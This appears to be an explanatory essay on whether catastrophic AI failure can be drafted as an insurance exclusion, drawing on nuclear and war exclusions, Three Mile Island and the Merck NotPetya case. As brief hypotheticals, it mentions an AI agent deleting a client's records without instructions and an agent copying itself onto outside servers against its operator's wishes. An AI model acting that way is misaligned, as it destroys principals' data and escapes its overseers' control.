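# Whether catastrophic AI can be defined as an excludable insurance peril

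## What an exclusion must do, and why AI is hard to exclude

An exclusion is a term in an insurance policy that removes cover for a stated cause or kind of loss. Most exclusions are routine, such as one for car accidents in a home policy. A few remove causes of loss that insurers consider too big to cover at any realistic premium, usually nuclear contamination, war and epidemic disease. Insurers can enforce these because someone can establish after a claim whether radiation, an army or a virus contributed to the loss. It is an open question whether a catastrophic failure or misuse of artificial intelligence could be excluded in the same way. The clause would have to be precise enough for a court to enforce, and narrow enough that a business that loses a day's trade to a bad software update can still collect.

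The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with US regulators on October 26. A company files this document before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic warned in it that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quoted the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, because companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. It is better evidence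 about insurers' capacity, since Anthropic buys insurance and knows what the market will sell it. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover the full amount of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions to ordinary business policies. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". The opposite mistake from the one Anthropic worries about could also do harm. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and suggests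 that a lack of cover could hold back AI more than it held back earlier technology.

### How a policy gives cover and takes it away

A policy begins with a grant of cover. Some grants list the perils, or causes of loss, that the insurer will pay for. Others are broader. A commercial general liability policy, the standard policy for American businesses, pays what the business owes to other people for injury or property damage, whatever the cause. Exclusions subtract from the grant. An insurer can print them in the policy or put them in an endorsement, a separate form that changes the policy's terms. Many exclusions contain a carve-back, which restores part of the cover they remove. For example, a policy that excludes earthquake damage may still cover a fire that the earthquake starts.

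Every exclusion has a trigger, a fact that must be true for the exclusion to apply. The policyholder must first prove that the loss falls within the policy's grant of coverage. The insurer must then prove the trigger, so it pays if the evidence is evenly balanced. In most American states, the policyholder must prove that a carve-back, an exception to the exclusion that restores coverage, applies.

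Courts also read unclear wording against the party that drafted it, which is nearly always the insurer. In a 2017 decision, New York courts stated the usual rule that exclusions "are subject to strict construction and must be read narrowly". An insurer must therefore state an exclusion plainly and then prove that the excluded event happened. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, a law firm's note for policyholders, already recommends these rules as a defense against broad readings of AI exclusions.

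If a policy never mentions AI, its grant of cover still applies. Insurers and lawyers use the term "silent AI" for cover for AI-related losses under a policy whose drafters did not have AI in mind. Jones Day suggests, for example, that a crash involving an autonomous vehicle may fall under general liability cover, discrimination by an AI hiring tool under employment practices cover, and the failure of a logistics platform under cyber or property cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares silent AI with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary property and casualty policies were paying for hacking losses that nobody had priced.

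The amount of silent cover is hard to measure because most policy wordings are private. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used public material to compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a visible position in 461 of the 1,430 pairings. The material described the threat as covered in 52.7% of those pairings and as excluded in 19.7%, while the wording was unclear in 27.5%. Marketing pages counted as evidence of cover, so 52.7% is an upper limit. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers remained silent on AI and that disputed claims could follow.

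### "Arising out of" and "caused by"

An exclusion also needs words that connect the excluded thing to the loss, and the choice of words can matter as much as the definition of the thing. Courts commonly take "caused by" to require a proximate cause, meaning the direct or dominant one. The phrase "arising out of" usually excludes a much wider range of losses.

Suppose a delivery driver looks at a phone and hits a cyclist on a street chosen by routing software with an AI component. If the policy excludes injury "caused by" AI, the exclusion doesn't apply, because the driver's inattention caused the injury. If it excludes injury "arising out of" AI, the insurer can argue that the exclusion applies, because without the software the van would have been somewhere else.

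New York law gives that argument some support. In *Maroney v. New York Central Mutual* (2005), the state's highest court considered an exclusion for injuries arising out of premises that the policy did not insure. The plaintiff argued that a person's careless conduct, not the condition of the premises, had caused the injury. The court sided with the insurer because the exclusion also covered conduct connected with the use of the premises. New York courts apply a "but for" test to such clauses. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2014), if none of the claims in a lawsuit could exist but for the excluded activity, the insurer need not even pay for the defense.

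Other courts read "arising out of" about as broadly, or more broadly. The federal Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, held that a claim need bear only "an incidental relationship" to the excluded conduct. IRMI's *Arising Out Of*, a survey of American cases, records a 2005 Florida decision that found the phrase unambiguous and broader than "caused by".

But courts disagree about how broadly to read "arising out of" in an exclusion. South Carolina's highest court, in *McPherson*, rejected the broad meaning because courts should read grants of cover widely and exclusions narrowly. An Illinois appellate court found the phrase both broad and vague, and concluded that it must be read against the insurer. A 2012 note by the law firm CBP described an Australian judgment that read the phrase in an exclusion as requiring a proximate cause. The same AI exclusion could therefore defeat the cyclist's claim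 in Texas but not in South Carolina.

Under the New York position, if a court finds a broad connecting phrase clear, it will not apply to that phrase the rule that ambiguous wording is read against the drafter. The drafter then has to narrow the exclusion through the definition of AI or a carve-back. Leung and colleagues counted only three of their 55 threats as squarely within the main standard-form exclusion for generative AI, but warned that a broad reading of "arising out of" could cover a much larger share.

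### Why insurers refuse some perils altogether

A home policy excludes car accidents because another policy covers them. Private insurers exclude war and nuclear contamination because they mostly do not want to cover those losses under any policy, and they would exclude catastrophic AI for the same reason.

Leung and colleagues condense the traditional tests of insurability to six. The loss should be accidental, and insurers should be able to estimate its likelihood and severity. Losses should be independent of one another, and the largest possible loss should be limited. The premium should be acceptable to both insurer and policyholder, and the policyholder should not cause the loss deliberately. Catastrophes mainly fail the tests of independence and limited maximum loss.

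Insurers need much less capital to cover independent losses than losses that strike every policyholder at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. Its expected claims are $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so a premium modestly above $10,000 per policy will cover claims in almost any year. If a single event with a 1% annual chance causes all the losses together, expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and owes $10 billion in the other.

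Most real risks lie between these extremes. If each of *n* policies has losses with standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Selling more policies shrinks only the second term toward zero. Even a ρ of 0.05 raises the standard deviation of the total bill in the example from $10 million to about $220 million, more than twice the expected bill.

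Insurers call it accumulation when many policies in one insurer's book suffer losses from the same cause at once. Policy limits do not prevent this, because a limit caps what each policy pays but not how many policies pay at once. Lyons gives a small-scale example in which one badly calibrated AI vision system passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. The larger fear is a fault in a foundation model, a general-purpose model that many businesses depend on.

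### Three questions for any exclusion

An exclusion meant for an uninsurable catastrophe has to satisfy more than the ordinary rules of drafting. Its trigger should pass three tests:

1. Can the insurer establish it from evidence available at claim time?
2. Does it separate the feared event from everyday losses?
3. Does it track the size or correlation that makes the event uninsurable?

The first test follows from the burden of proof. The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and it has to answer a claim within months. A fact is of little use to it if the fact emerges only after years of investigation, or only from records that a third party will not hand over. This makes attribution, the finding that a particular actor or system caused an event, particularly difficult.

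Everyday losses matter because customers buy cover for them. In this field, they come from ordinary software failures: the bugs, outages, bad updates and wrong settings that insurers already cover, whether or not the software contains AI. A clause that excludes these along with the catastrophe removes the cover customers wanted instead of isolating a peril, and a court that reads exclusions narrowly may well refuse to apply it that broadly.

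A clause can do well on the first two tests and still fail the third. An exclusion for injury from any weapon made with an AI model's help is one example. Police might recover the conversations with the model, and the exclusion would not apply to ordinary bugs. But it would bar a claim for a clumsy attempt that injured one bystander, a loss any liability insurer could afford, and the insurer would still have to pay for a faulty model update that stopped work at 50,000 firms.

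### Cause, tool, product or background

Investigators can look for radiation, an enemy attack or a pathogen, and most losses involve none of them. AI differs in both respects. Lyons describes it as already drafting marketing copy, screening job applicants and helping to design products. Investigators will therefore often find AI somewhere in the history of a loss, but its presence does little to show whether an exclusion should apply.

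Leung and colleagues distinguish four roles that AI may play in a loss. It may be the cause, the tool somebody used to bring the loss about, the product that failed, or merely part of the factual background. Their example of AI as a tool is the 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup, in which criminals cloned a finance chief's face and voice for a video conference and obtained a $25 million transfer. Whether an exclusion applies to each role depends on the words that link the loss to AI, such as "arising out of". The last column below assumes a court that reads that phrase broadly.

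| Role of AI | Example | Excluded if "caused by" AI? | Excluded if "arising out of" AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An AI agent deletes a client's records without instructions to do so | Yes | Yes |
| Tool | A fraudster obtains a transfer with a synthetic video | Doubtful, since the deceit is a human act | Probably |
| Failed product | A factory's AI vision system passes defective parts | Probably, unless a technician's error was the dominant cause | Yes |
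| Background | Routing software sends a van to the street where its driver hits a cyclist | No | Arguable |

Neither wording would suit an insurer worried about catastrophe. The narrow wording might miss a mass attack in which a human used AI as the tool, which is among the events people fear most. The broad wording catches that attack, but perhaps the cyclist's case too. Real events can also fall into more than one row. Leung and colleagues point to attacks in which stolen login credentials for one AI-enabled tool give access to many customers' systems. The same attack can count as a cyber event, an AI failure and an excluded liability event under different policies.

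### Two meanings of "catastrophic AI"

The phrase "catastrophic AI" can name a kind of event, and reports on Anthropic's filing describe several such events. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and also describes the danger of people using models to build deadly weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These events count as catastrophic AI because of how the system behaves or what the person using it intends.

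The phrase can also refer to the size of a loss, as it does in the warning about insurance capacity. In that sense, it covers any loss where the claims exceed what insurers can pay, whether a machine escaped control or an engineer shipped a bad update.

An event can easily fit one of the two meanings without the other. An AI agent might copy itself onto outside servers against its operator's wishes, as in the most alarming scenarios, and take its owner's technicians only a week to deal with. An ordinary configuration error in a widely used model might interrupt tens of thousands of businesses and cost billions. An exclusion for the alarming behavior would bar the claim for the first event, which any insurer could afford, and leave insurers to pay for the second in full. An exclusion based on total losses would in principle treat both correctly, but a policyholder with one modest claim could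 not know whether it was covered until somebody had added up everyone else's losses.

A usable definition has to draw on both. A catastrophic AI loss is one in which an AI system's conduct or output materially contributes to mass casualties, or to damage too large or too correlated for private insurers to bear. This describes the peril well enough, but an insurer could not use it as policy wording. The phrase "materially contributes" is likely to reopen the argument about causes, and a claims handler cannot tell from a single claim whether damage is too large for private insurers, because that depends on the whole market.

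## Radioactive contamination: a trigger that instruments can measure

A technician with a detector can measure radiation that people cannot see or feel, often weeks after an accident and far from it. An insurer relying on a nuclear exclusion therefore seldom has to argue about whether contamination was present. Insurers have also had a long time to work on the wording, as most of the London market's standard text dates from the 1950s, according to Intelligent Insurer's *LMA Wordings Forum revises language to help cover nuclear sector* (2017).

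### Substances and places, not a technology

The London clause for marine policies fits on one page. Its full title is the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Radioactive Contamination, Chemical, Biological, Bio-Chemical and Electromagnetic Weapons Exclusion Clause* (2003), and the market calls it CL370. It overrides anything in the policy that conflicts with it, and it excludes loss "directly or indirectly caused by or contributed to by or arising from" any of five things:

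1. radiation or contamination from nuclear fuel or nuclear waste
2. the hazardous properties of a nuclear installation, reactor or component
3. any weapon or device that uses fission, fusion or radioactive matter
4. the hazardous properties of any radioactive matter, with a carve-back for isotopes in peaceful use
5. any chemical, biological, bio-chemical or electromagnetic weapon

These connecting words are at least as broad as "arising out of", the phrase that could defeat the cyclist's claim over routing software. They cause less trouble in CL370 because the listed items are so specific. Suppose a crane drops a crate of control panels bound for a nuclear power station. The exclusion does not apply, because nothing radioactive, toxic or explosive in the panels caused the damage.

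Drafters have had to adjust the list over time. The *Institute Radioactive Contamination Exclusion Clause* (1990), which CL370 replaced, excluded only a nuclear "weapon of war", and a criminal gang's bomb might not have counted as one. Cefor's *Clause 26*, a note from the Nordic marine insurers' association, says that in practice all marine policies now carry a radioactive contamination clause, and that the later version excludes nuclear threats from every source. Insurers apply the exclusion so uniformly because losses could accumulate. The Swedish Club's *Section 7 Nuclear risks* explains that one accident could involve several ships and large parts of a harbor, and that the liabilities could exceed all the marine cover available.

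American liability policies use a longer form, the Insurance Services Office's *Nuclear Energy Liability Exclusion Endorsement* (2001). It excludes injury and damage from the "hazardous properties" of "nuclear material", which it defines by reference to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines a "nuclear facility" by equipment and, in one case, by the weight of material present. Equipment for processing enriched uranium or plutonium counts if the policyholder has more than 25 grams of plutonium or uranium-233 on the premises, or more than 250 grams of uranium-235. A claims handler can check those amounts against an inventory without judging how dangerous the premises were.

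London insurers' own clause for American liability policies, NMA 1256, works in nearly the same way. A French version from the insurer Beazley names the same American and Canadian nuclear insurance pools as the Insurance Services Office form. Insurers still use this kind of wording. Beazley's *Nuclear Exclusion* (2024) modified an American professional liability policy in October 2024, and it too begins with injuries for which a nuclear energy policy already covers the policyholder.

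Definitions tied to physical equipment go out of date. The American form defines a reactor as apparatus for sustaining fission, so the definition would not include a fusion plant. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Nuclear Energy Risks Exclusion* (2023) adds fusion machines and their fuel. It also treats building a nuclear plant separately from operating it. An insurer may cover construction work if the policy excludes irradiation and contamination. For the most radioactive part of a reactor, that permission ends when the operator loads fuel, or at another physical milestone agreed with the local nuclear pool. The parties can therefore look up the date of each change in cover.

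### Why drafters could spare isotopes

Hospitals treat cancer with radioactive sources, and factories use them in gauges that measure the thickness of sheet metal. An exclusion for all radioactive matter would remove cover for these businesses as well as for reactor accidents. CL370 avoids this with a carve-back. Its exclusion for radioactive matter does not extend to isotopes, other than nuclear fuel, that are being prepared, carried, stored or used for commercial, agricultural, medical, scientific or similar peaceful purposes.

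This exception is the closest existing model for an AI exclusion that leaves ordinary software covered, and it depends on a physical difference between nuclear fuel and other radioactive material. A hospital's cobalt source is radioactive, but it cannot sustain a chain reaction, even if it is misused or damaged. The drafters could therefore write "other than nuclear fuel" and rely on laboratory tests to tell the two apart. The purpose test matters less. If a thief packs the cobalt into a bomb, the use is no longer peaceful, but the exclusion for radioactive weapons would apply anyway.

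Other wordings have a similar effect. The Lloyd's Market Association form does not exclude radioisotopes that have reached their final stage of fabrication for a use other than fission or fusion. *Rule 73 Nuclear perils*, from the Norwegian marine insurer Gard, restores cover for carrying "excepted matter", a term from a British statute of 1965. The American liability form also treats the cobalt as nuclear material, but a carve-back is hardly necessary because the exclusion would not normally apply at a hospital, which is not a nuclear facility.

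Insurers could also afford to offer the carve-back. McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, an actuarial paper from the late 1960s, describes an endorsement that American fire insurers sold to hospitals and factories for clean-up after a spill. It covered contamination only from material on the policyholder's own premises, and only if those premises held no reactor or reactor fuel. McClure explained that such an accident could not add to nuclear losses from elsewhere, so an insurer could treat it as an isolated claim. But McClure warned insurers to check their own reinsurance first, because it would not cover a laboratory studying even minute amounts of plutonium. Insurers still sell limited and broad versions of this cover, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Radioactive Contamination Coverage* (2018).

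Suppose an insurer excluded AI but copied this carve-back, restoring cover for models "used for commercial, medical or scientific purposes". An accountant whose software misreads an invoice would then be covered. But that software may run on a foundation model that 50,000 other firms also rent, and a fault that stopped all of them would also happen in peaceful commercial use. Because the harmless model can't be separated from the catastrophic one, the carve-back would restore cover for the loss that the insurer most wanted to exclude.

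A threshold for training computation would be a less stable trigger than the 25 grams of plutonium. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Better training methods keep lowering the computation that a given ability needs, whereas plutonium has the same properties now as in 1954. An exclusion based on computation would also apply to the accountant, since large models do a great deal of ordinary work.

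### Where an excluded claim goes

Nuclear exclusions developed alongside a separate system of insurance. Without it, they would be much harder to defend, because they could leave victims with nothing. According to McClure, reactor owners in the 1950s wanted limits of $50 million or more, which no single insurer could provide. In 1956 American insurers formed three pools, in which well over a hundred companies each took a fixed share of every risk. Together the pools could initially issue $60 million of liability cover and $60 million of property cover for one site. Foreign reinsurers supplied about a third of the capacity.

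The insurers had now committed as much as they could afford to the pools. If their ordinary fire and liability policies had also covered a reactor accident, they would have paid for the same event many times over. McClure says the companies introduced the exclusions to stop their limits from "pyramiding" in this way. The exclusions keep the risk in the pools, where insurers can add up their exposure. Lloyd's still applied this logic fifty years later. *Radioactive contamination and nuclear exclusions* (Tolle 2007) told Lloyd's insurers to use a nuclear exclusion unless they could demonstrate expertise in nuclear perils and systems for controlling accumulation.

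The wording of the American liability exclusion follows from this arrangement. Its first paragraph excludes any injury for which the policyholder is also insured under a nuclear pool's policy, or would be if that policy had not paid out its full limit. It does not mention radiation. The next paragraph excludes injury from nuclear material for which federal law requires someone to hold financial protection. In both cases, a court can decide much of the question by reading another policy or a statute.

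The pool's policy has to be broad enough to cover what other policies exclude. Many countries make a plant's operator solely liable for a nuclear accident, and American law comes close to the same result through insurance. The standard policy appears in *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (1960), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal rules. It covers the operator and "any other person or organization" legally responsible for the damage, except the federal government. If a faulty valve causes a release and the neighbors sue its manufacturer, the operator's policy covers the manufacturer too, so there is money to pay the claim before anyone settles which company was at fault.

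The standard homeowner's policy excludes nuclear contamination, so an insurer can refuse a claim from a family whose house lies downwind of a damaged nuclear plant. The family can claim against the plant's operator instead. The operator's policy covers physical damage as well as the loss of use of property evacuated because of possible contamination or imminent danger.

The sums are now much larger. As of July 2026, federal rules require the operator of a large power reactor to hold $500 million of primary cover. If claims exceed that, operators must pay up to about $158 million per accident for each large reactor in the country, in yearly installments of no more than about $25 million per reactor. For ninety reactors, these payments would total up to $14.2 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up this system, also caps the industry's liability, and a severe accident could cause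 more damage than the cap lets victims recover.

The replacement cover has gaps as well. PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Energy Liability Exclusion* (2009) compares a company that supplied parts to Three Mile Island with one that supplied parts to Chernobyl. The exclusion for suppliers applies only to damage to the plant itself at Three Mile Island, because other paragraphs and the pool deal with the neighbors' claims. At Chernobyl it applies to the neighbors' claims too, and the American pool does not cover foreign reactors.

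Even with nuclear damage, insurers could not always identify the cause, because a detector shows that contamination is present but not the order of events. Early on, they considered covering only nuclear perils in the pools' property policies and leaving fire to ordinary insurers. McClure reports that they gave up the idea because, after an explosion at a reactor, nobody might be able to tell whether the blast caused the nuclear damage or a nuclear fault caused the blast. The pools instead sold a single policy for all perils on the site.

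### A trigger with numbers in it

None of these exclusions specifies a minimum dose, but American law uses one for a different purpose. In 1966 Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act to make claims easier after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The test for such an occurrence has been the same since 1968. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find both a substantial release and substantial damage, each outside the plant's site. The table gives the figures in sections 140.84 and 140.85 of the federal rules. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the effect on the body.

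| Criterion | Any one of these findings is enough |
|---|---|
| I. Substantial release | Someone offsite received, or could have received, a dose above 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin |
| | At least 100 square meters of offsite property has contamination above a set level, such as 4 millirads an hour of beta or gamma radiation (40 on adjoining land that the operator holds) |
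| II. Substantial damage | Five or more people offsite died or went to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the material |
| | One person has lost $2.5 million or more, or everyone together has lost $5 million or more |
| | Fifty or more people have each lost $5,000 or more, and the total is at least $1 million |

This is a form of certification, since a named body declares that an event meets a definition. The declaration removes defenses that the plant's operator could otherwise raise in court. Claimants no longer have to prove negligence, defendants cannot argue that a claimant contributed to the injury, and the time limit for suing is longer, but claimants must still prove their injury, its cause and its cost. The declaration therefore helps victims to collect, unlike an insurance exclusion, which would stop them. Cristian Trout has proposed an AI counterpart,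 the "Critical AI Occurrence".

The Commission has applied the test to the most serious accident in American nuclear power, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a reactor there suffered heavy damage and released some radioactive material, and the governor advised some people living within five miles to leave. More than a year later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination* (1980) concluded that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

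The Commission's staff made the radiation test as easy to pass as they reasonably could. They calculated the dose for an imaginary person who kept moving to the most radioactive spot throughout the accident, and added a wide allowance for measurement error. The resulting upper estimates were still 4 to 25 times below the thresholds. The largest dose to any real person was probably about 75 millirem, less than one 250th of the whole-body threshold. Lawyers for local residents argued that a child who stayed downwind at the site boundary for 43 days would have exceeded the thyroid threshold, but the Commission rejected that scenario as unrealistic. It also said it treated the thresholds as a guide rather than as rigid limits, so the decision still involved some judgment.

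The second criterion, damage, was much harder to apply. Residents had sued over mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, and the Commission made no finding because it found these losses too difficult to estimate. Its rules had assumed that an accident could hardly cause substantial damage without a substantial release. The evacuation undermined that assumption, because people lost money by leaving even though little radiation reached them.

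Insurers and others had paid more than $70 million in damages and expenses, mostly for evacuation, by the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). This was more than 14 times the $5 million threshold, although the Commission never decided how much of it would count. The Commission proposed new criteria in 1985, including a whole-body threshold of 5 rem, but withdrew them in 2000 and kept the old ones. It had also become more confident that experts could estimate financial losses in time. Public Citizen attacked the outcome on behalf of the residents it had represented in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000).

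The victims' compensation did not depend on the label. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the industry's trade body, reports that people with evacuation losses received prompt payment, and that a federal appeals court dismissed about 2,000 health claims in 2003 because the plaintiffs had not shown that they received a large enough dose. Dose therefore served both as a measure of the whole accident and as evidence of what had happened to each person.

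A catastrophic AI trigger based on money would have the same problem as the second criterion. Suppose a developer warns that its model may be compromised, and thousands of firms switch it off for a week. Their losses could be enormous even if the model never did anything wrong. Inflation also reduces the real value of any sum written into a definition, whereas a dose of 20 rem stays the same. The $5 million threshold has not changed since 1968, so a much smaller disaster can now meet it.

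### What an AI clause could borrow

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares frontier AI with four industries and finds nuclear energy the most direct parallel, because in both fields the harm could exceed anyone's ability to pay. The paper acknowledges the objection that nuclear weapons have centralized control and physical constraints that AI lacks, and answers that its comparison is with civilian power stations. That answer may be fair in a paper about developers' duties, but it does not help someone drafting an exclusion. A power station, with its fence, operating license and fuel inventory, is if anything more physically constrained than a weapon.

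An AI model has no equivalent of a dose. The contamination limits count only radiation above the natural background, which investigators can subtract. No one knows how to subtract the ordinary presence of AI from a business that uses it every day. An AI model also has no single site, because copies may run in several data centers and, if its developer has released it for download, on machines the developer cannot see. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. The company's responsibility for bad advice may be fairly clear, but the model developer's remains unsettled.

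Some of the evidence in an AI case could be better than in a nuclear one. A commercial model has an identifiable developer, and its logs may record which version ran, what instructions it received and what it did next. If an AI agent deletes a client's database, such a log can establish the order of events. The reactor insurers could not count on having that evidence after an explosion. But while radioactive material decays at a known rate, a company may delete its logs after thirty days or never keep them. Even a complete log would show only that the model was involved in the loss, which does not make the loss catastrophic.

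The link to replacement cover is a more promising feature to borrow. An ordinary business policy could exclude AI losses for which a developers' pool already insures the policyholder, just as the American nuclear form does for nuclear losses. A court would compare two policies, and the pool would take on the hard questions about size and correlation, which it could negotiate with a few developers instead of with every business that uses their models. But somebody would have to create the pool first, and Anthropic's warning about insurers' capacity suggests that private insurers could not fund a large one alone. The nuclear pools did not have to bear the whole risk themselves, because the Price-Anderson Act limited what the industry could owe and, in its early decades, backed them with government money.

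## Hostile acts: a trigger that depends on who acted

A war exclusion depends on who acted, whereas radioactive contamination is the same peril whether a careless technician or an enemy army releases it. A warehouse fire may look much the same whether an arsonist or a soldier lit it, so an insurer relying on a war exclusion has to show who was responsible and in what capacity.

Soldiers and warships are usually easy to recognize, and courts decided the harder cases one at a time. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to apply a war exclusion to an airliner seized by two armed hijackers, because only a government, or a group that governs in practice, can wage war. In 2019 another court applied similar reasoning to rockets that Hamas fired from Gaza into Israel.

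The act must also have a military character. During the Vietnam War, a drifting parachute flare burned down a milk plant near Saigon. Nobody identified the plane that dropped it, but a court still enforced the exclusion because the flare was obviously part of a military operation. Decades earlier, two ships in a wartime convoy had collided through bad navigation. A court held that the collision was not a war loss, even though the ships were sailing together only because of the war.

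Malware makes it harder to establish who acted and whether the act was military. Attackers can hide their identity, and a program that destroys a company's files does not look like military action even if a government sent it.

### Merck and the NotPetya malware

On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya malware began disabling computers at Merck, an American drug company. The attackers had hacked the developer of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government, and hidden malicious code in the program's updates. A Merck server in Ukraine downloaded those updates automatically. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a decision of the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, records that the malware infected about 10,000 Merck machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in total. It displayed a ransom demand, but most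 users could not recover their files. It also spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the largest oil producer.

Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. The company claimed under 26 property policies with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. These were "all risks" policies, which cover any cause of loss they do not exclude, and they expressly covered corruption of data and software. The insurers relied on an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

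Merck reported the loss in July 2017, and most of the insurers denied the claim in August 2018. By then their consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. According to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), the CIA also blamed Russia in 2018, and the British government did so later. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian systems too.

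The New Jersey courts decided the case without settling who was responsible for the attack. The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will or a desire to harm. A trial judge rejected this in 2021, and three appeal judges agreed in May 2023. They held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack through a civilian accounting program did not qualify even if a government had ordered it.

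The appeal judges gave two main reasons. First, courts read exclusions narrowly, so the insurers could not rely on the broadest dictionary meaning of "hostile". Second, no court had ever applied similar wording outside a war or concerted military action. The trial judge had also reasoned that insurers knew governments were carrying out cyberattacks but had left the old wording unchanged, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

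*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, calls the decision wrong because it reads an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare into the clause and ignores the word "hostile". This objection has some force. The exclusion applied in peacetime and to a government's agents as well as its armed forces, so its drafters evidently meant it to cover something less than open war. But the insurers' reading was too broad. If ill will were enough, the exclusion would apply when a customs office destroyed a shipment out of spite.

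Eight insurers were still disputing about $699 million of cover when the appeal judges ruled. They settled in early 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear their appeal, so the decision stands in New Jersey but no higher court has ruled on it. Simmons & Simmons think an English court might well disagree.

### The cyber war clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, had already published four model exclusions for cyber policies, LMA 5564 to 5567, in November 2021. Lloyd's then required that, from March 2023, all standalone cyber policies exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. The association revised the clauses in January 2023, and the revised versions have an A or a B after the number.

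All four clauses exclude losses from war and from cyber operations that form part of a war, but they differ in how they treat state cyber operations outside a war. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) is the strictest. The second clause allows some cover up to a limit that the parties specify, according to Jenner & Block's *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*. The fourth, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), allows the most cover.

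| Clause | State operation that does major harm to a state | Any other state operation outside a war |
|---|---|---|
| LMA 5564A | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA 5565A | Excluded | Covered up to a specified limit |
| LMA 5566A | Excluded | Covered |
| LMA 5567A | Excluded, except for computers outside the harmed state | Covered |

Rosanes (2026) writes in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that LMA 5567 is the most widely adopted of the four in the Lloyd's market. To rely on it outside a war, an insurer has to prove that there was a cyber operation, that a state was behind it, and that it did enough harm.

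The 2023 version defines a cyber operation as the use of a computer by a state, or by someone a state directs or controls, for certain purposes, including disrupting a system and copying or destroying information. Under this definition, Merck's insurers would no longer have had to argue over "hostile", because it does not require military action, though it still requires a purpose. A government department that sends out a faulty software update by mistake has used a computer and caused disruption, but disruption was not its purpose.

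### Who decides that a state was responsible

The original version of LMA 5567, which the Lloyd's Market Association still publishes as *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), relied mainly on governments to attribute attacks. Its "primary but not exclusive" test was whether the government of the country where the affected computers were located had blamed another state. While that government was deciding, the insurer did not have to pay and could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible. If the government took unreasonably long or declined to decide, the insurer had to prove attribution with other available evidence.

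This rule gave both sides something definite to look for, but the policyholder had to wait for payment and might run out of money before any minister made a statement. The 2023 version drops the ban on payment. Insurer and policyholder now consider the reasonable evidence available to them, which may include an official attribution, and the insurer keeps the burden of proof. The B versions contain no attribution terms. *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), the Lloyd's Market Association's list of wordings it has assessed, includes a dozen with no agreed method of attribution, and insurers who use them must explain to Lloyd's how they expect to handle it.

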